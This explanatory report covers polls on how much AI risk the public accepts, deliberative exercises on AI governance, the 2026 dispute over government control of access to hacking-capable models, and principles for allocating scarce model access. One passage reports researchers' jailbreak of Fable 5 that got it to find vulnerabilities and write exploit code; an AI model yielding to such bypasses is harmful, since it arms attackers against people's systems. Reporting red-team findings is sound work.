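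Even more people, 86%, agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The question included no drawbacks or opposing arguments and didn't specify who would control the switch. On another question, 84% agreed with a single statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. Respondents who doubted the risk but still wanted Congress to prepare for it had no good way to answer.

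Majorities still favor caution when survey questions mention a trade-off. Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% prioritized speed. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates this survey to September 2025 and adds that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. "Maintain rules" is a milder demand than "strictly regulate", which may explain some of the difference between 80% and 59%.

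Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less enthusiastic about regulation, but more of them wanted it than opposed it.

These polls agree enough to show that most Americans want more caution, but none shows how much. In the Verasight survey, 80% of respondents would let the government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". Taken literally, this would let the government block every powerful model, since they all pose some risk. Presumably most respondents had a serious risk in mind, but the question didn't specify how serious.

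People can support safety rules without thinking mainly about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The polls described here took place before September 2026, when, according to Axios, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Attitudes may have changed since then.

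### The votes on data centres

In November 2026, local ballots on data centres gave some Americans a rare direct vote on an issue related to AI. Opponents campaigned mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Voters can oppose a data centre for these reasons without holding any view about bioweapons or extinction, so the results are weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk people would accept.

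The alternatives offered probably affect people's answers here too. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57% preferred a local ban on data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules, with protections for workers.

### How much risk would people accept?

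A survey of 933 Australians came closer than the American polls to measuring acceptable risk. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. Expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than aviation's, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. UQ News (2026) compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

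That comparison implies about 600,000 expected deaths a year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000 for each of the world's 8 billion people. This risk fails the aviation test by a factor of 4,000, but is just within the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 that Britain sets for someone living near a nuclear plant. The AI experts' higher figure, equivalent to 4.5 million deaths a year, would be more than five times the British limit. The same estimate can therefore look outrageous or barely tolerable, depending on the industry chosen for comparison.

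The 94% figure probably reflects a demand for AI to be very safe. Few respondents are likely to have known aviation's death rate, and hardly anyone would accept something more dangerous than flying without knowing the benefits. In Fischhoff's 1978 study, people accepted more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. Australians might also accept more risk from an AI system that cured cancer, and less from one that mainly wrote advertisements.

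Asking people to estimate the probability of catastrophe themselves works even less well, because their answers vary too widely to be a good basis for a safety limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees at a Harvard University event. Before it began, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%. When a 2023 survey put a similar question to AI researchers, the median was 5%. The two medians aren't directly comparable, because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend and their question added the word "unimpeded".

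Experts have trouble with such questions too. The 1,321 researchers who answered the 2023 question gave a mean of 16.2%, more than three times their median, because some gave very high numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part, later regretted it and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

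Very small probabilities are especially hard to judge. In an experiment published in 2001, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people about a chemical plant whose chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these numbers reacted much the same whichever one it was, even though the largest risk was 100 times the smallest. People distinguished between the risks better when the researchers described other dangers in some detail for comparison.

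This is a reason not to use a telephone poll to choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, but the public can still take part in the decision, because people can judge whether a risk is worth taking without estimating it themselves. A group could hear that the hypothetical model from earlier in the report would probably cause one attack every 500 years, killing 1,000 people, and would save 50 lives a year through medical research. Its members could then say whether they would release the model, and how their answer would change if the attack killed a million people or if most of the benefits went abroad. Analysts could work out a risk limit from the answers.

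### What happened when people deliberated

That kind of discussion takes longer than a poll. Several organisations have brought members of the public together to discuss AI, but mostly on other questions.

In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The group was recruited to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles that won broad support, about half of which overlapped with its own. It was not obliged to use that model in its products and kept its own principles for them, although it later added one about disability from the exercise. Participants voted on each other's statements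 without discussing them, so the project was closer to a poll than to a citizens' assembly.

In the same year, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample answers questions before and after reading balanced material and talking in small groups. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most thought it was acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans and use past conversations as long as users knew. Meta chose the topic and did not have to follow the participants' advice.

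Two smaller groups considered how to govern AI. Eleven people, selected at random to reflect the diversity of England's population, followed events around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Their recommendations included a global governing body for AI that would bring together citizens, affected groups, academics and businesses, similar to the panel the experts favoured a year later. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, 60 residents chosen by lottery met over three weekends to advise on European AI policy. Neither group could require a government to follow its advice.

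None of these groups set an acceptable chance of catastrophe. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for structured public deliberation on how often high-risk AI systems should be allowed to fail and notes that no major jurisdiction has taken the necessary action.

There is therefore no direct evidence that deliberation would help the public set such a limit well. It could correct some of the problems with polls, because participants can ask what a number means, compare it with familiar dangers and question experts who disagree. But whoever picks the speakers and writes the briefing could strongly influence the result. If an AI company organised the assembly, people would have good reason to question how the speakers were chosen.

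## Who chose which organisations could use the most powerful models in 2026?

At the start of April 2026, AI companies alone decided who could use their most capable models. By the end of June, US officials had forced one company to switch off two models and were commenting on another company's list of customers. Congress passed no law in between. Nearly all of these choices concerned the danger that attackers would use the models to break into computer systems.

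### How Anthropic and OpenAI picked their first users

On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws that the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

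Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for getting the model to defenders before attackers had anything similar. It began with 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later put the total at roughly 50, although Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* put it at around 40, including at least two in the federal government. Partners could search their own software and open-source software for security flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

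Anthropic itself chose the partners for Project Glasswing. Its launch announcement describes the kind of organisation it wanted but gives no test that an outside organisation could use to see whether it qualified. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each had code that attackers could exploit with catastrophic results. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

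This rule is sensible when places are scarce, because fixing a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But it favours big suppliers. A small hospital with its own old software would not qualify, however badly it needed help. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such capabilities, but at this point it had let in only about 200 organisations.

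OpenAI let people apply for access through its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme started in February with automated identity checks for individuals, who still had to follow rules against stealing data or making malware, according to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after the Glasswing launch, announced the programme's expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The company wanted to use "clear, objective criteria", such as proof of identity, and planned to automate more of the decisions. It also said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which sounds like a criticism of Anthropic's approach.

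By 7 May OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a publicly known software flaw. If an ordinary user asks GPT-5.5 for a working attack on the flaw, the model refuses or offers safer help. A verified defender gets the attack code to check whether their repairs work. Only users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, can have the model try the attack on a live system. OpenAI did not intend this version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and it was mainly more willing to help. OpenAI was therefore limiting who could use abilities that its public model already had, whereas Anthropic was limiting who could use its model at all.

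The two approaches were more alike at the highest level of access. OpenAI reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure, so it too had to judge whose systems mattered most. Identity checks can confirm who people are but not what they plan to do, so OpenAI also monitored use and required stronger account security.

At this stage, the government was a customer and a tester. Federal agencies that wanted OpenAI's model went through the same vetting as companies, according to Axios. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements from 2024. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) describes the tests as voluntary.

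### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The Federal Register published the full order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a secret test and a voluntary framework.

The classified test measures how good a model is at hacking. Officials must also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides this after consulting other officials. Officials may share results with developers "as appropriate".

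Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose trusted partners to get the model early, in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the day when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The public gets the model later, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have it to themselves. If a developer handed over a finished model on 1 September, the government could study it until 1 October, when the partners would get it, and the public might then wait another two weeks or six months. Just Security points out that the order doesn't expressly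 explain what the 30 days are for, but press coverage suggests that officials would use them to look for and address vulnerabilities.

Section 2 of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help smaller defenders, including "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", get security tools and, where appropriate, covered models. This could correct the bias towards large suppliers. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay.

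Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section can be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. David Sacks, then the chief White House adviser on AI, secured this limit because he feared that licensing would lead to regulatory capture by the biggest companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The clause restricts only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order as grounds to sue the government, including companies that officials leave off the list of trusted partners.

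Londoño, a scholar at the Cato Institute, told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction but that giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent". Londoño warned that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls against Anthropic, which the licensing clause does not cover.

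### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter.

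The directive banned only foreigners from using the two models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Estimating users' locations wouldn't have helped, because the ban covered a French engineer in Chicago but not an American in Paris. The directive took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to collect passports.

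The government acted because of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was one of the original Glasswing partners. They had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials that Friday, Trump agreed it was a risk, and the government imposed the restrictions the same day.

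Anthropic complied but objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It said the jailbreak was narrow, because it unlocked one kind of behaviour and not the model's full hacking ability. It added that outside testers, including some from the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

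Anthropic's most important objection was that Fable 5 added little marginal risk. When it tried the same tasks on other models, it found that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these results are right, attackers lost almost no capability when Fable 5 went offline.

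This is a strong argument against a long ban, but a weaker one against a short precautionary suspension, because Anthropic tested only what Amazon's researchers had obtained from the model. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a broader jailbreak would have given attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials who had just learned of a successful bypass could reasonably have wanted a few days to find out how much it exposed. But nationality was a poor basis for the restriction, because American criminals could use a jailbreak just as easily.

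Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to stop a release, but under a law whose process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics also wrote to the administration to express concern (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*).

### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates on which the government relaxed the restrictions.

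| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves access for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the export controls | Government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Back for the approved US organisations, with talks continuing about the other Glasswing partners |

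The export controls therefore lasted 18 days, and Fable 5's users waited 19. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives the length as two weeks, which matches the 14 days before the first organisations could use Mythos 5 again. Bove puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from customers doing ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. This suggests the original safeguards were already good, though it is Anthropic's account of the government testers' view.

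Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to any future model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. It said it would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. It is hard to tell what officials had demanded, because some of this continued earlier work and Anthropic presented all of it as its own commitments. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which could mean much more than fixing a jailbreak.

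Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored close to zero on the first measure. The scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June, although the companies drafting it have an interest in keeping their models online.

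The episode left the government with lasting influence over access. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Anthropic had chosen the first Glasswing partners itself, but was now coordinating with officials about which American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted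 to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model, and two cheaper versions in a limited preview, reportedly for about 20 organisations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The company's own rules would have allowed one, because it judged that Sol had not reached the Critical threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. It based this on tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, in which Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. For about two weeks, the government therefore accepted less risk than OpenAI would have.

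The selection was informal. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared names with the government, which gave feedback, and describes the first customers as government-approved. OpenAI's announcement mentions only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording does not make clear whether OpenAI needed officials' consent or whether they rejected anyone.

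OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". It called the preview a short-term step towards wider release, and hoped to develop a "repeatable process" with the administration for later models. Altman told employees much the same in a memo. Sacks, who had by then stepped back from his White House role, publicly objected to the new direction. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that he warned that restricting access to the best American models could undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race.

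The administration gave OpenAI what Axios called the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, after a 13-day delay. Google cooperated without a public dispute. It announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a hacking-focused model (Forlini, 2026).

### The partner list and the secret framework

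Officials continued to have a role in choosing users after the preview. On 17 July, CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central government body to decide which partners could use new models early. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, companies would need US government approval before bringing partners into a launch. This requirement would cover Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar group of partners. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called participation voluntary and that CNBC's anonymous sources disagreed.

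The list of trusted partners reportedly grew to roughly 100 organisations, but the government published no criteria for joining it. An organisation left off can't tell whether officials considered it unimportant, thought it insecure or never looked at it. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. Applicants had been better informed in the spring, when a company that failed OpenAI's identity check knew what the check was for, and one that Anthropic turned down could at least compare itself with the 100-million-person estimate.

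The framework called for by the executive order was ready a few days after its 1 August deadline. Officials invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other large technology companies to review the completed version at the White House on 4 August (Schwartz and Palazzolo, *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and companies without an invitation could only guess at its contents, as Axios first reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

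The public knows about the framework only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The executive order based the designation on hacking ability alone, so the reported definition could also cover other models, such as one that is good at designing biological weapons.

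The framework excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. This is an odd gap if the aim is to prevent misuse, because developers can't recall these models. Some developers of open models still saw the exclusion as a disadvantage, because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

During the review of up to 30 days, a model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff could not use the model freely while officials examined it. If so, the framework would be one of the few arrangements that limit how developers use their own models internally. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and a company could have been using such a model internally for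 months by then.

The order makes the hacking test classified. This is reasonable because a published test could show attackers what to look for and help developers train their models to score below the threshold. That doesn't justify hiding how organisations apply to become trusted partners or how long officials can take to decide. The order neither requires nor forbids the government to publish the framework. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

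### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the charge most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It says the administration now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them, without explicit authority from Congress. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to a president having this power alone and using it in secret.

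People with very different politics made similar complaints. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Joe Biden's approach.

A White House official quoted by Quartz denied that the government approves releases and said that companies decide their timing and scope. The executive order supports this as a matter of law, since section 3 creates no duty to submit a model and no penalty for refusing.

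A licence is permission a company must have before it acts, so it matters what happens to a company that refuses a request. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, Anthropic declined a voluntary request and then received a compulsory order. OpenAI got its own request less than two weeks after the directive and complied. It may have agreed with the government's concerns, but it also knew that the Commerce Department could shut a model down in an evening. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

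The White House could therefore be right that it doesn't formally approve releases, even though companies have strong reasons to wait for its approval. The reports that Lutnick wanted agencies to have "approved" GPT-5.6, and that the administration then gave it a green light, fit the critics' description better. "Licensing" is a reasonably accurate term for the treatment of closed models with exceptional hacking abilities, but not of AI models in general, because open models and less advanced closed ones appear to fall outside the framework.

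An ordinary licensing system would also give companies some protection. An airline that applies for a permit can read the standard it must meet, receive reasons if the regulator refuses and appeal to a court. In practice, developers of covered models now need the government's approval but lack these rights. The evidence for this is still limited, because much of it comes from anonymous sources, the known delays lasted less than three weeks, and no company is known to have released a covered model against the government's wishes since June.

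### The position in December

On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. Security teams can apply for a level based on the kind of work they do. Every level includes Anthropic's most capable models at the time, with fewer blocks on security tasks, and existing Glasswing members are moving to a level called Specialized Access. The change brings Anthropic closer to OpenAI's method of checking applicants instead of picking a short list of important organisations.

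Applicants still can't find out how much influence officials have over these choices. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, such as which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Models already public stay available. As in April, the company is withholding its newest models because it doesn't think its safeguards are good enough, and it will judge for itself when they are. But lifting the pause may no longer be enough to make a new model public. If the model is as good at hacking as Mythos, Anthropic has promised federal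 testers early access to it, and under the order's framework they could have it for up to 30 days before the trusted partners do.

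## What would be a fair way to share out access?

Hospitals were rationing scarce treatments long before AI companies had to decide who could use powerful models, and some of the hospitals' choices now look bad. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated dialysis machines partly by judging each patient's worth to society, and favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight rules for sharing out organs, vaccines and other treatments. Most of these rules have a counterpart in sharing out access to AI.

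Persad and colleagues distinguish between insufficient rules and flawed ones. An insufficient rule leaves out something that matters. A lottery, for example, gives the same chance to a patient who would gain 40 years from a treatment and one who would gain only four months. A flawed rule depends on something that shouldn't matter. The seemingly neutral rule "first come, first served" favors wealthy and well-connected people, who hear about a treatment sooner and can travel to it faster. A fair system can combine several insufficient rules, but it should leave out the flawed ones.

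They also deny that doctors can allocate treatment on purely medical grounds, because knowing a patient's prognosis doesn't settle how much it should count. The same applies to a company that claims to choose its partners purely on security grounds.

### How access to a model differs from a scarce organ

Unlike a donor heart, a model can be copied almost for free. Access becomes scarce when the developer limits the number of users for safety, or lacks the computing power to serve everyone. If safety is the constraint, better safeguards would let the developer accept more users. If computing power is the constraint, the developer can divide it, which isn't possible with a heart, so five applicants could each have a fifth of the computing time.

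A transplant mainly helps the patient who receives it, but access to a powerful model also affects people who don't have it. Someone with access can use the model to repair a widely used program, which protects everyone who installs the repair. They can also use it to attack people who are still waiting for access.

Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest patients first, partly because this can assume that the shortage will soon end and the others can be treated later. That assumption is often true for AI, which makes it more reasonable to serve the most exposed applicants first. The public got GPT-5.6, for example, only 13 days after the selected partners did. But attackers gain access over time too. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are about eight months behind the best ones, so a hospital that waits a year may get the model after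 criminals have something similar.

### Two places and five applicants

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decides it can safely give two outside organisations access for the next few months. Five apply. The figures here are invented.

| Applicant | People who rely on its systems | Yearly chance of a serious attack, without and with the model | People spared per year, on average | Offer for a place |
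|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 20 million | 0.5%, 0.4% | 20,000 | $10 million |
| Group of rural hospitals | 500,000 | 10%, 9% | 5,000 | $100,000 |
| Unpaid maintainers of a widely used software library | 100 million | 2%, 1.5% | 500,000 | Nothing |
| University safety laboratory | None directly | Not applicable | None directly | $50,000 |
| Water utility abroad | 2 million | 6%, 4% | 40,000 | $1 million |

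The hospitals face the greatest danger but gain little from the model, because they have nobody who can run it properly. The laboratory wants to study the model itself.

| Rule | Who gets the two places | People spared per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Nobody, unless the developer admits all five | 0, or 565,000 |
| Ability to pay | Bank and water utility | 60,000 |
| Greatest benefit | Maintainers and water utility | 540,000 |
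| Priority to the least protected | Hospitals and water utility | 45,000 |
| Priority to defenders (differential access) | Bank and maintainers | 520,000 |
| Exclusion by individual risk | Bank and university laboratory | 20,000 |
| Lottery | Any two | 226,000 on average |

The totals leave out any attacks the new users might carry out or make possible, so the developer can't simply admit everyone.

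### Choosing by benefit or by need

Equal access means nobody has to judge which applicants deserve the model. But with only two places for five applicants, the developer can treat them equally only by turning them all away, which helps no one.

Choosing the greatest benefit avoids this waste. The maintainers and the water utility would together spare nine times as many people as the two highest bidders. But it is hard to decide what counts as a benefit. In the table, a frozen bank account counts the same as a cancelled operation. If we counted each person affected by a hospital attack ten times, the hospitals' total would rise from 5,000 to 50,000, which is more than the water utility's.

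Ee and Kraprayoon describe the same choice in cybersecurity. A developer can prioritise organisations with the widest reach, such as cloud providers, whose improvements help many customers at once. Or it can prioritise by consequences and begin with the operators of power and water systems. They don't give a single formula for this choice, and it's hard to see how anyone could without deciding how many frozen accounts are as bad as one cancelled operation.

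The hospitals have the best claim if the developer gives priority to the least protected. They face a 10% chance of a serious attack, while the bank can hire more security staff if it doesn't get the model. But a place could be wasted on them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that hospitals need their systems running all day, so they can't repair every flaw as soon as someone finds it. Finding flaws faster may even help attackers if the hospitals can't repair them in time.

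This is mostly an argument for giving the hospitals help as well as access. If the developer or a government also sent engineers, and the chance of an attack fell from 10% to 2%, access would spare 40,000 people a year, as many as at the water utility. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for such engineering teams. They cite an American programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

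The hospitals might not need access to a powerful model themselves. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), an earlier report that Ee and Kraprayoon helped to write, proposes that a tightly controlled operator could use such a model to test other organisations' defences. The hospitals would get a list of their weaknesses without getting the model, though they would still need someone to fix those weaknesses.

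### Putting defenders ahead of attackers

*Asymmetry by Design* proposes a strategy called differential access, which shapes who can use an AI system's hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. For low-risk abilities, a developer would encourage everyone to use the model. As the risk rises, it would check and monitor users more closely, and it would give only a few chosen defenders access to the most dangerous abilities.

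The report ranks defenders by how much other people depend on them and by how well they could use and protect the model. Organisations that score highly on both, such as the makers of major operating systems, are "keystone defenders". They share first priority with critical organisations that need help to use the model, including many power and water companies. Security researchers come next, because they can find flaws in software that other people rely on.

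The bank ranks high. The maintainers, the hospitals and the water utility are all critical but would need help, so who gets the second place depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is to repair widely used software, the maintainers get the second place.

The best argument for differential access is that refusing everyone doesn't stop attackers from catching up. They can steal a model, build one or wait for an open one, while defenders who follow the rules go without. R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* goes further and argues for wide access, since banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait.

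But the developer must be able to tell defenders from attackers, and a trusted organisation can still have a dishonest employee. The requirement to protect the model well also favours large companies. *Asymmetry by Design* strongly recommends admitting only defenders that meet basic security standards, which the rural hospitals might fail for the same reason they need help. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that attackers can look for weak targets anywhere, while each defence must work in one organisation's messy systems. A scheme that protects the 50 best-run companies could therefore shift attacks to everyone else.

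Excluding applicants by individual risk is simpler to justify, because people lose access only if they would endanger others, much as a dangerous driver loses a licence. In the example, this rule excludes the hospitals because their logins are easy to steal, the maintainers because some work under false names, and the water utility because the developer can't check its staff. That leaves the bank and the laboratory, and the number of people spared falls to 20,000, the lowest for any rule that fills both places.

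A risk check is still useful as a first filter, as long as it judges applicants individually and not by the groups they belong to. The US directive of June 2026 instead treated every foreigner as a danger. The developer should also let applicants fix any problems it raises. The hospitals could use secure login devices, and the maintainers could prove their identities privately.

### Drawing lots

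In a lottery, each applicant would have a 40% chance of a place. The maintainers would probably not get one, and there would be a 10% chance that both places went to the bank and the laboratory.

People tend to dislike lotteries when the stakes are high. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, members of the public discussed how hospitals should ration treatment and rejected a lottery as inappropriate for decisions about people's lives. They preferred first come, first served, but worried that better-off patients would arrive sooner.

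Persad and colleagues would still include a lottery in a combined system, because it is quick and hard to corrupt. A company couldn't gain a place by lobbying an official if places were drawn at random. *Lottery or Triage?* recounts how experts early in the COVID-19 pandemic recommended a narrower use of random selection, to choose between patients with similar prognoses. Oregon has also used a lottery to give out public health insurance.

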